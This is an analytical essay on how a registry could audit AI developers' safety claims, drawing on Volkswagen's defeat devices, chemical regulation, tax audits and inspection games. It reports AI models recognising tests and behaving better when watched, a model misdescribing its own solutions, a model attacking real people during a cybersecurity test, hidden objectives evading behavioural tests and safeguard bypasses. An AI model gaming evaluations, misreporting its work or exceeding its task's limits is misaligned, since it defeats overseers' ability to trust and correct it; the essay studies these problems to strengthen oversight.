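A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. The developer would first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights. With each answer, the developer would supply a proof that the answer came from a model with that fingerprint. An auditor could check the proof without seeing the weights and, unlike with an enclave, without trusting a chip maker.

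These proofs require a lot of computation. Schnabl and colleagues describe an existing proof system as orders of magnitude slower than their own prototype, which already ran about 110 times slower than a GPU. Proving every answer in a long evaluation of a frontier model therefore looks impractical for now. Proofs may be more useful for small models or for spot checks on a few answers. They also have the same blind spots as enclaves, since a proof can be correct even if the question was badly chosen.

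### Good records of a weak test

A result with accurate records can still come from a weak test. If the testers ruled out web search and repeated attempts, the 24% score is poor evidence of what customers could do with the model, even if every hash matches and the log shows exactly 36 correct answers.

Toxicologists have had a similar argument about bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* criticises American and European food regulators for giving special weight to two industry-funded studies that followed Good Laboratory Practices (GLP), and much less weight to a large number of independently replicated studies that did not. In a later letter, *Good Laboratory Practices*, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) explained that they objected to treating GLP as a reason to prefer one study's findings over another's, not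 to its original purpose of reducing fraud through better record-keeping.

*Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* defends the regulators by arguing that GLP lets them audit the raw data and reach their own conclusions, and that many laboratories have tested the reliability of most of the required methods. This is a fair defence of a well-studied toxicology test, but it depends on those trials as well as on the records. AI registries will often lack such trials, because two organisations seldom report results on the same model and test.

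Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check or if the evidence does not support the conclusion. Good records help with the first problem but not the second. A registry that awards a "verified" label after tracing a score should therefore state that the label covers the score, not the safety claim the developer drew from it.

### Trade secrets and security

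Developers have good reasons not to hand over all these records. A competitor could copy a model from its weights, and the prompts may reveal how the developer gets the best performance from it. A log of the virology test could help someone cause harm, and every extra copy makes a leak more likely.

Most of the records can stay with the developer, though. Under GLP, the laboratory keeps the raw data in its archive, and inspectors come to read them. An AI registry could likewise hold only the plan and the hashes. If it later chose to examine the claim, it could use the hashes to check whether the developer had since changed the files.

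*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes several ways to limit access to confidential information. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. Companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems.

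Auditors with less access can be less certain of their findings. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out any serious deception. The best current practice reaches only the first level, and the two highest are not yet feasible.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. This could help an auditor search a huge archive, but it is a poor way to trace a score, because the auditor would have to trust the summary instead of the developer. For the virology test, a simple program that the auditor and developer had both inspected could read the log on the developer's computers, count the correct answers and release only the total.

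## Testing the registered model again

Records can show that a developer reported its own test faithfully, but an auditor has to test the product people use to find out whether it behaves as the filing describes. If the auditor only repeats the test the developer expects, the result may be worthless, as regulators found with Volkswagen's diesel cars.

### Volkswagen

Before a new car model goes on sale in the EU, an authority approves it after tests on a sample vehicle, a procedure called type approval. Until 2017 the emissions test took place only in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes. The United States also relied on laboratory tests. Volkswagen installed software that recognised these tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software ran the emission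 controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road. Regulators call such software a defeat device.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, had engineers at West Virginia University use portable equipment to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit when tested on rollers in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so faulty equipment was an unlikely explanation.

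Volkswagen blamed technical problems for its diesel cars' high emissions and recalled the cars for a software update. Californian officials tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat emissions tests, but only after regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

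Since September 2017 the EU has required new vehicle models to pass a road test with portable equipment as well as the laboratory test. The road limit was at first 2.1 times the laboratory limit, which gave makers time to adapt and allowed for less precise measurements. Since September 2020 national authorities have also had to check vehicles already on the market, with at least one test a year for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in their country the year before. The European Commission can test vehicles too.

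An AI registry that reran a developer's own questions in the developer's set-up would catch a made-up score but not a model that behaves differently for customers. To detect such a model, the auditor needs new questions and the same access as a customer.

### "It can" and "it cannot"

Some claims are much easier to re-test than others. If a developer claims that its model can break into a certain kind of computer system, one successful break-in proves it, as long as luck is not a plausible explanation. A single right answer to a multiple-choice question would not be enough, because the model could have guessed it.

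A claim that the model cannot do something, or that a safeguard holds, depends on how hard the testers tried. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold improvement. Every system they tested was still vulnerable. An auditor who stopped after an hour would have recorded that the newer safeguards held.

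Testers can also fail because they don't think of the right approach. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after its release. It concludes that current tests are not enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

The number of attempts matters as well. A model that solves a dangerous problem on 1% of attempts will fail most short tests, but a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An auditor re-testing the developer's claim from the earlier example, that its model cannot help a beginner grow a virus, should state how many people worked on the test, for how long, with what tools and with how many attempts per question. Others can weigh a finding of "no useful help" only if they know what effort it rests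 on, such as 400 hours of work by two virologists.

### How much a clean record proves

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with seeing no failures. When p is small, this rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

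| Trials without a failure | Failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | Below about 10% |
| 300 | Below about 1% |
| 3,000 | Below about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Below about 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 billion | Below about 1 in a billion |

One failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a chatbot that receives a million relevant requests a day could fail 100 times a day.

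*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies a much stricter standard. Google DeepMind had made a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) claiming that its model lacked the abilities needed for scheming, or secretly working against its developers. The reviewers point out that makers of other systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method can do this by testing behaviour alone. The last row of the table shows that it would take 3 billion trials. A registry could run 30,000 automated trials on one claim in a few days, but 3 billion would be infeasible for most tests.

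The rule also requires independent trials that resemble the use in question. Asking one question in 300 slightly different ways gives much less information than asking 300 different questions. The reviewers found that 9 of DeepMind's 11 tests of situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, measured essentially the same ability, which leaves about three separate tests. A sample of ordinary requests is also weak evidence of how a model will respond to attackers, who search for the rare request that works and then use it repeatedly.

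### When a re-test gives a different score

Suppose a developer files a score of 80% and the auditor's re-test gives 74% on 200 questions. If the 80% is exact, for example because the developer averaged many runs over a very large set of questions, only the re-test is uncertain. Its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200), or 2.8 points. The six-point gap is about 2.1 standard errors, just above the usual cut-off of 1.96. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time.

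If the developer's figure also came from 200 questions, it is uncertain too. The standard error of the difference is then 4.2 points and z is only about 1.4, so a gap this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The auditor could not fairly accuse the developer on that evidence. Each side would need about 380 questions for a six-point gap to reach the cut-off. A registry therefore needs to know how many questions a filed score is based on, which developers often leave out.

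When both sides have used the same 200 questions, the auditor can compare the answers one by one. Suppose the developer recorded 160 right answers and the auditor 148. If 14 answers changed from right to wrong and only 2 from wrong to right, luck is a poor explanation (z = 3). If 34 changed from right to wrong and 22 from wrong to right, the model may just be erratic (z ≈ 1.6). This comparison requires the developer's full log.

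A significant gap still doesn't prove that the developer filed a false score. Reuel and colleagues found that when several organisations measured the same model on the same test, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. An auditor can narrow down the cause by testing twice, once with the developer's settings and once with the settings customers have. If only the developer's settings reproduce the score, the score is accurate but may be inadequate evidence about the product. If neither does, the auditor has reason to doubt the score's accuracy and should ask for the records.

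On a test of dangerous knowledge, a re-test score higher than the registered one suggests that the developer understated the risk, while a lower score may only mean that the auditor was worse at getting the model to perform well.

Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose a developer files a score of 90% on 50 physics problems, and the auditor's answer key is wrong on four problems that the model solved correctly. The auditor will measure 82% and may conclude that the developer exaggerated.

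Mistakes can also favour the model. When software flagged runs of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 for cheating on a task, the blogger peralice at first assumed that the software was wrong, but then found that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. Anthropic made a similar mistake when it searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found three incidents but missed a set of records containing a fourth. Before publishing a finding, a registry should therefore let the developer see the marked answers and object, as ECHA does with its draft decisions.

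### The tested model and the one people use

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven chatbots. The researchers took voters' questions from Google's search suggestions and had collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races by late October. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to these questions one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

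Anthropic questioned whether the researchers had tested the product that voters use. The company said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the study used its API, an interface through which other companies' software uses the model (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, for the US broadcaster NPR). The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from the API and the website and found them similar.

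Anthropic's objection was reasonable, because a chatbot's website can add instructions, filters and web search that the API leaves out. The nonprofit's comparison is a good answer if it covered enough of the same questions on the same dates. But the comparison was an internal check, so outsiders could not judge whether it did.

Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports that Opus 4.7 searched the web on 92% of more than 600 prompts about the midterms, and Sonnet 4.6 on 95%. This is consistent with the nonprofit's findings, because a model can search the web and still give the wrong deadline. Anthropic presented the result as evidence that users get up-to-date information, but supporting that conclusion would require checking the answers.

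The same dispute arose in 2024. According to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*, a Meta spokesman called the findings of a similar test "meaningless" because they did not exactly match what a person would normally see. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes a case where the interface seemed to matter. When asked where to vote in a certain postcode, ChatGPT named a specific government website, while the API version had earlier pointed to an unofficial one. But the tests took place on different dates, so an update could also explain the difference.

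Developers and auditors can test something other than the deployed product in several ways:

| What may differ | Example | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The developer updates the model after filing | Compare hashes and repeat the test after major changes |
| Settings | The test allows one attempt and no web search | Use both the filed settings and those customers have |
| Interface | The API lacks the website's instructions and filters | Put the same questions to both on the same day |
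| Safeguards | The developer turns them off to measure raw ability | Test capability claims without them and safety claims with them |

Turning safeguards off is often the right choice, because a refusal would hide what the model can do, and an attacker might later get around the refusal. Anthropic notes that cybersecurity tests normally run without the protections that come with released models. But results from such tests cannot show whether the safeguards on the released product work.

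To check safety claims, a registry could buy access through ordinary accounts that the developer cannot identify as the registry's, much as the West Virginia engineers measured ordinary cars. Testing a model without its safeguards requires the developer's help. Even the AI Office, which has legal powers to evaluate general-purpose models, would have to ask for that access.

Re-tests of the most capable models can also cause harm. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the system was misconfigured and had access to the real internet. An auditor who wants realistic conditions therefore has to make sure that the test environment is actually isolated.

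The results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They propose that every audit finding state the conditions under which it is valid and expire automatically when they no longer hold. Anthropic, for example, told NPR that it had recently updated Claude's default instructions for requests for voting advice, so a re-test of its election answers after the change would have examined a different product.

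### Models that recognise tests

Language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and recent ones often do, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect a test.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, for which reviewers examined the model's internal activity during simulated conversations. In 43% of the conversations, they found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. Cheema criticises the card for not estimating whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An auditor would need both estimates to correct the reported results.

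Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models' awareness of tests rose from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months.

Models may behave differently when they suspect a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often two Anthropic models took a forbidden shortcut on one task, with and without a sentence telling them that the task was part of a benchmark. With the sentence, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a few days on this work and calls it very tentative, but it suggests how a filed score could mislead. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across peralice's whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, yet seemed to exploit weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5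 in a more ordinary task.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where the models had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring did, and the effect reversed when the researchers named the wrong objective. The models that most often guessed the objective wrongly had the largest gaps.

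The two results do not necessarily conflict, because they involve different models and tasks. But they mean an auditor cannot assume that test awareness always makes a model look safer, and has to measure the gap for each model. The best way is to compare test results with a sample of real use, the equivalent of Volkswagen's road test. OpenAI has begun tracking the gap for its own models. An outside auditor would need access to customers' conversations, or at least to results that the developer computed from them under supervision, and both raise privacy problems. Such records may also be getting harder to interpret. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in its tests of unreleased models, several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

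*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Developers sometimes argue that such behaviour should not count because the model believed that nothing was real. The paper examines a case in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

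An auditor should give more weight to a failed safety test than to a pass, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test might act differently with customers. A failure still shows that the model misbehaved, even if it suspected a test.

### What testing behaviour cannot settle

A model that hides an objective can pass the same tests as a harmless one. Seth and Sankarapu therefore argue that governments now expect evidence that no behavioural test can provide. They accept that such tests can show that a model has a capability, or put limits on its bias, but not that it is free of hidden objectives or a tendency to deceive.

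*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves, within its model of testing, that behaviour gives a lower limit on what a system can do but no upper limit unless the system cooperates, because a capable system can act exactly like one that lacks the ability. If the tester's methods do not overcome the concealment, giving the system more time or more attempts does not help, but a more discerning tester might.

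*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses models that misbehave only in situations that are rare in tests. If such a situation comes up once in 10,000 test questions, an auditor who asks 300 questions has a 3% chance of encountering it. Choosing later questions based on earlier answers does not remove the problem. But if the auditor has access to the model's internals, the number of samples needed depends on the quality of the detector and the precision required, not on how rare the situation is in tests.

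Both results show that a model could, in the worst case, fool every test of its behaviour, not that current models do. In the experiments on test awareness, testers detected the change in behaviour by comparing models under different conditions. The worst-case results are a good reason to reject a claim of certainty, but a weaker reason to dismiss a large and varied set of tests.

How much governments demand is also debatable. Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks, and rated California's law as requiring access that independent verifiers do not have. But that law mainly requires developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish a summary of their findings. A developer can comply by writing "we looked for signs of a hidden objective in these ways and found none", and an auditor can check that claim by repeating the search. The auditor could not verify the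 stronger claim that the model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu want laws to separate these kinds of claim, so a registry could address much of their objection by controlling how developers word their filings.

Seth and Sankarapu answer the objection that regulators already accept test results, combined with a careful safety case, for aircraft and medical devices. They say that engineers understand how those products fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions in which the products operate. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case illustrates the difficulty with AI. DeepMind's argument was partly circular because it relied on tests to show that its model lacked situational awareness, and a model with even a modest amount could have had the means and the incentive to do badly on those tests.

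Looking inside the model could help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that a behavioural test may reveal a request that defeats a safeguard without giving any clue as to why it works. Seth and Sankarapu cite a blind exercise in which teams with tools for examining a model's internals were much better at finding its hidden objective than a team without access to the model's data. They propose a trial in which a developer would support a claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons, with three kinds of internal evidence:

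- a detector that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a request falls under the claim
- an experiment that disables the parts of the model thought to produce the refusals, to see whether the refusals stop
- a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training

An independent verifier would reproduce all three inside an enclave, using thresholds the developer had not set, and publish the result even if the attempt failed. Seth and Sankarapu think the detector and smaller versions of the experiment are feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The full set is not yet practical for the largest models, which are the ones the American laws cover.

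They think the strongest objection is that evidence from inside a model could be just as fragile as evidence from behaviour and only look more scientific. A detector can work well without identifying what causes the behaviour, and a developer could train a model to satisfy it. Requiring three kinds of evidence to agree makes this harder but not impossible. They say that governments should ask for more modest claims if the trial failed. They would also largely change their minds if, within two to three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside models.

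Other researchers would avoid the question of what a model's objectives are by designing controls that limit the damage either way, such as a second system that checks the model's actions and blocks dangerous ones. Seth and Sankarapu reply that many laws require an answer to a different question from the one these controls address. Evidence about controls may still be more useful to a registry, because an auditor can re-test a control directly. Testers can instruct a model to attempt 300 different forbidden actions and count how many the control stops. If it stops all of them, its failure rate is probably below 1%, though only for the kinds of attack the testers tried.

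## How many entries and claims to audit

Tracing records and re-testing models take time, so a registry can check only part of what it receives. Lawmakers can require it to check a set percentage of filings, as they did in REACH. A regulator can also calculate how many checks it needs to find a problem of a given size, which often gives a very different number.

### From 5% to 20%

REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band. Under that rule, ECHA checked more than 2,700 dossiers, covering a quarter of high-volume substances, according to CIRS's *ECHA is to Improve the Compliance of Registration Dossiers*. In June 2019, ECHA and the European Commission agreed in ECHA's *REACH Evaluation Joint Action Plan* to raise the minimum. According to the European Commission's news article about the plan, *Chemicals* (2019), the aim is to check 20% of dossiers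 in each band and at least 30% of substances.

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* (2020) made the increase law in April 2020. ECHA had until the end of 2023 to select 20% of the dossiers for 100 tonnes or more a year, and has until the end of 2027 to do the same for smaller volumes. The European Commission explained that its own reviews, ECHA's reports and a German study indicated a significant number of deficient dossiers. The last registration deadline had also passed in 2018, so ECHA knew how many substances it had to deal with and could plan better. The Commission chose 20% because it considered that share realistic given ECHA's resources, and did not calculate what share would reliably uncover bad dossiers.

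ECHA met the first deadline. JD Supra reports that the agency had checked around 30% of the higher-volume dossiers by the end of 2023. Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* reports 34% a year later. The share across all volumes was then 23%, so the share for smaller volumes must have been lower.

One weakness of a quota is that an easy check can count as much as a hard one. Führ and colleagues report that most checks between 2012 and 2014 covered only specific parts of a dossier and concentrated on gaps that software could easily find. The 20% minimum is meant for checks on all the legal requirements, and ChemRadar reports that 190 of the 214 checks in 2025 were full ones.

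ECHA also looks briefly at many more substances than it checks in detail. It reported that by the end of 2023 it had assessed about 92% of the substances registered above 100 tonnes to decide which needed more data or regulatory action. An AI registry could likewise read every filing quickly and audit a few claims thoroughly.

### Calculating the sample

Suppose a share r of the claims in a registry is false, and an audit notices a false claim with probability s. Auditing one randomly chosen claim then exposes a false one with probability r × s. The chance that n audits expose none is (1 − r·s)ⁿ. A registry that wants to find at least one false claim with a given confidence sets this chance equal to 1 − confidence and solves for n:

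n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − r·s)

At 95% confidence, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Share of claims that are false | Auditors notice every false claim (s = 1) | They notice half (s = 0.5) | They notice a quarter (s = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 29 | 59 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 119 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 239 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,197 |

This is the rule of three from the discussion of re-tests, with claims in place of trials, so n is roughly 3 ÷ (r·s) and doubles if the auditors' skill halves.

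The formula assumes a very large registry. In a small one, each accurate claim that auditors check raises the share of false claims among those left. If a registry holds 200 claims and 10 are false, auditors who recognize every false claim they check need 51 audits instead of the 59 the formula gives.

A fixed percentage works badly in a registry this small. Auditing 5% of the 200 claims means 10 audits, which have a 41% chance of including a false claim. Auditing 20% means 40 audits and raises the chance to 90%. In a registry of 20,000 claims with the same share of false ones, 5% means 1,000 audits, which would almost certainly include some false claims. REACH's percentages apply to tens of thousands of dossiers, so an AI registry that copied them could do far too few audits.

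Finding one false claim is also a modest goal. If 5% of claims are false, 59 audits that catch every false claim they check will find three on average and leave the rest in the registry. Estimating the share of false claims takes a larger sample. If the share is around 10%, a registry needs about 385 audits to estimate it to within three percentage points, and more if auditors miss some false claims.

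### Random and risk-based selection

A regulator can audit claims at random or focus on those it thinks are most likely to be false. For example, a registry might hold 1,000 claims, 100 of which screening software marks as suspicious. Suppose 30% of the suspicious claims are false, compared with 4% of the rest, and an audit always detects a false claim. If the regulator can do 100 audits, it would find 30 false claims by auditing all the suspicious ones, but only six or seven on average by choosing at random from the whole registry.

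But the 900 unsuspicious claims include 36 false ones, more than half of all the false claims, and the targeted audits would miss them without the registry knowing. By also auditing a random sample, the registry can estimate the overall rate of false claims and check whether its screening works. If it used 80 audits on suspicious claims and 20 on randomly chosen others, it would find about 25 false claims instead of 30, which is a reasonable tradeoff for that information.

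ECHA mostly targets the dossiers it checks, so its failure rates do not represent all dossiers. Under the amended regulation, it must give priority to dossiers that meet certain criteria, "but not exclusively", which leaves room for random checks.

### Random tax audits in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does both. Besides its ordinary audits, it examines a random sample of individual tax returns to measure how honestly and correctly people file. Many people considered an earlier version of this programme too burdensome, according to the IRS, and three attempts to run it again in the 1990s failed for lack of support from Congress and others. The agency started the present National Research Program in 2000. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), by the US Government Accountability Office, gives the approximate sample sizes:

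| Tax year | Returns sampled | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | First sample |
| 2006 | 12,800 | The IRS began combining three years of smaller samples |
| 2007–2015 | 12,500–14,200 a year | – |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Temporary cut to save money |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 a year | New minimum sample, with fewer examiners |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half chosen by the old method, half with AI models |
| 2020 | 1,500 | AI models only; smaller because of the pandemic backlog |
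| 2021 | 4,000 | 1,500 from the whole population, 2,500 likely to owe much more tax |

From these audits and other data, the IRS estimates that taxpayers paid on time about 85% of the tax they owed for 2014 to 2016, leaving a gap of $496 billion a year. The IRS could not make such an estimate from targeted audits alone.

The programme also gives a realistic value for s. Examiners found $145 billion a year in tax that individuals had underreported. The IRS compared examiners with one another, estimated what a hypothetical best examiner would have found, and raised the figure to $278 billion. On that estimate, examiners found about 52% of the underreported tax, and only 43% for people who run their own businesses. IRS officials say the adjustment could be too high or too low. Still, auditors of AI claims have less experience than tax examiners, so a registry would be unwise to assume an s much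 above 0.5.

The IRS cannot easily test its adjustment because it cannot audit the same taxpayer twice, but an AI registry could have two teams audit the same claims separately. If one team found 12 false claims, the other found 10, and 6 were on both lists, then the first team found 6 of the second team's 10. Its s would be about 60%, and the true total would be about 20 (12 / 0.6). This works only if the teams do not tend to miss the same false claims. In an IRS pilot, two groups of examiners reviewed the same returns from very rich taxpayers and generally identified different issues.

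A registry should audit a larger share of the claims that outsiders can't check. Taxpayers misreport about 1% of income when someone else, such as an employer, reports most of it to the IRS, and about 55% when there is little or no such reporting. AI claims also vary in how easily outsiders can check them. Anyone can find out whether a model writes Portuguese, but only the developer knows how many times it ran a test.

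Cutting the sample has made the results less precise, especially for small groups. The sample used to include more than 2,500 returns claiming a tax credit for low earners, and now includes fewer than 500 a year. GAO also criticised the IRS for not fully documenting the AI models that help choose returns.

People can distrust a selection even when a regulator calls it random. In July 2022 a news outlet reported that the IRS might not have chosen 2017 and 2019 tax returns for audit at random, and the head of the IRS and members of Congress asked the agency's inspector general to review the selection (TIGTA 2022). An AI registry could avoid such doubts by publishing a hash of its numbered list of claims and then using the result of a public lottery to pick which claims to audit.

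### Why targets must be hard to predict

Registrants react to how a regulator chooses which entries and claims to audit. Mathematicians have studied this problem since the arms-control debates of the 1960s using inspection games, which model an inspector with limited resources facing someone who may gain by cheating. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) works through the simple case of ticket checks on public transport. If inspectors check everyone, all passengers pay and the money spent on checks is wasted. If they check nobody, passengers have no reason to pay. Under either rule, one side will want to change its behaviour. The stable solution is to check each passenger at random with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, that is 5%. A passenger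 who never buys a ticket then pays, on average, one €60 fine every 20 trips, the same as 20 fares. If inspectors noticed only half the fare dodgers they checked, they would have to check 10% of passengers.

In Munich the actual checking rate was roughly the model's recommended rate, yet fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests that one reason was that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time to avoid a check.

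If a registry always audited the virology claims of a developer's newest model, the developer would prepare those claims carefully and could be careless, or dishonest, about the rest. The registry can still concentrate on important claims, as long as every claim has some chance of an audit. Avenhaus notes that inspectors should put more effort where there is more to gain from cheating.

The date of an audit should be unpredictable too. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses how an inspector can spread a few inspections over a longer period when the inspected party can count them. Suppose a registry can visit a developer once in four quarters, and a developer caught cheating loses as much as it would have gained. The paper's formula gives a 1 in 5 chance of a visit in the first quarter. As long as no visit has taken place, the chance rises to 1 in 4 in the second quarter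 and 1 in 3 in the third, and a visit is certain in the fourth.

If the registry publicly commits to these odds, the developer does best in this model by obeying the rules as long as the registry has a visit left. After the visit, the developer faces no further checks until the next year, so a registry should keep a second, unannounced visit possible.

### Auditing every developer and some of the claims

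REACH has tens of thousands of registrations, so ECHA must leave most of them unchecked. The American laws on frontier models cover few companies, but each company may file many claims. A registry under those laws should probably audit every developer each year and sample each developer's claims according to how much harm a false one could do.

Suppose 10 developers each have four models, and each model comes with 25 claims, for a total of 1,000 claims. At each consequence level (high, medium and low), 5% of the claims are false, or 50 in total, and auditors notice half the false claims they examine. The registry audits every high-consequence claim, a quarter of the medium ones and 5% of the low ones, choosing at random within each developer's filings. The last two columns compare this plan with 220 audits spread randomly over all claims.

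| Consequence of a false claim | Claims | Audits | False claims noticed on average | With 220 purely random audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, such as "cannot help a beginner grow a virus" | 120 | 120 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Medium, such as an error rate on medical questions | 280 | 70 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Low, such as the languages a model supports | 600 | 30 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 220 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

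Both methods find the same number of false claims, but the first finds over four times as many of the high-consequence ones. The probability of detecting a false claim is the chance that it is audited times the chance that the audit reveals the problem. This probability is 50% for high-consequence claims, 12.5% for medium-consequence claims and 2.5% for low-consequence claims.

Visiting every developer matters most if false claims cluster in one company, as they might if its managers tolerated them. Suppose all 50 false claims came from one developer and made up half its claims in each group. The plan examines 22 claims from each developer, so it would miss the problem about 0.2% of the time. If the registry instead chose two developers at random and audited all 200 of their claims, it would miss that developer in four years out of five.

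The workload seems manageable. If re-testing a high-consequence claim took 20 working days and checking any other claim took three, the plan would need 2,700 days of work a year, or about 12 full-time auditors. These times are guesses, and trials with human volunteers would take much longer.

Under this plan, however, a clean result is weak evidence about any one developer. If 5% of a company's claims were false, its 22 audits would still find nothing 57% of the time. To have a 95% chance of noticing a problem of that size at every company, auditors would have to examine 90 of each company's 100 claims. A registry should therefore not treat a clean annual audit as proof that a developer's other claims are true.

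Sorting claims by consequence also makes it easier to hide a false statement in the low group. A statement about which version the developer tested may look harmless but support the claim about viruses. If the registry placed that statement in the low group, the audit would have only a 2.5% chance of detecting that it was false. The registry, not the developer, should sort the claims and put each supporting statement in the same group as the most serious claim that depends on it.

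The registry should also consider how likely each claim is to be false. A claim that would do slightly less harm if false may deserve an earlier audit if it is much more likely to be false. The registry could move suspicious claims up a group while keeping the random audits in the lower groups. The random audits would also let it estimate the overall share of false claims, though only roughly. Even if auditors noticed every false claim, an estimate of 5% from one year would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. Combining three years of results, as the IRS did with its smaller samples, would reduce the margin to about three points.

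Honest developers may object that they deserve fewer audits than companies with a record of false claims. A registry could reduce a developer's medium- and low-consequence audits after several clean years. It should keep the high-consequence audits, because a developer could build up a good record and then use it to hide a dangerous model.

The argument for visiting every registrant depends on there being few of them. In a database with thousands of providers, as the EU's list of high-risk systems may become, auditors would have to sample companies as well as claims.

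### China's sample sizes

Within a single audit, the auditor must also decide how many of a model's answers to examine. China sets minimum numbers of answers for the safety assessments that providers submit when they file a public chatbot. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists these minimums in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. Providers may do the assessment themselves or hire an outside firm.

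| What the provider samples | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data checked with software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers to test questions | 1,000 questions for each checking method | 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

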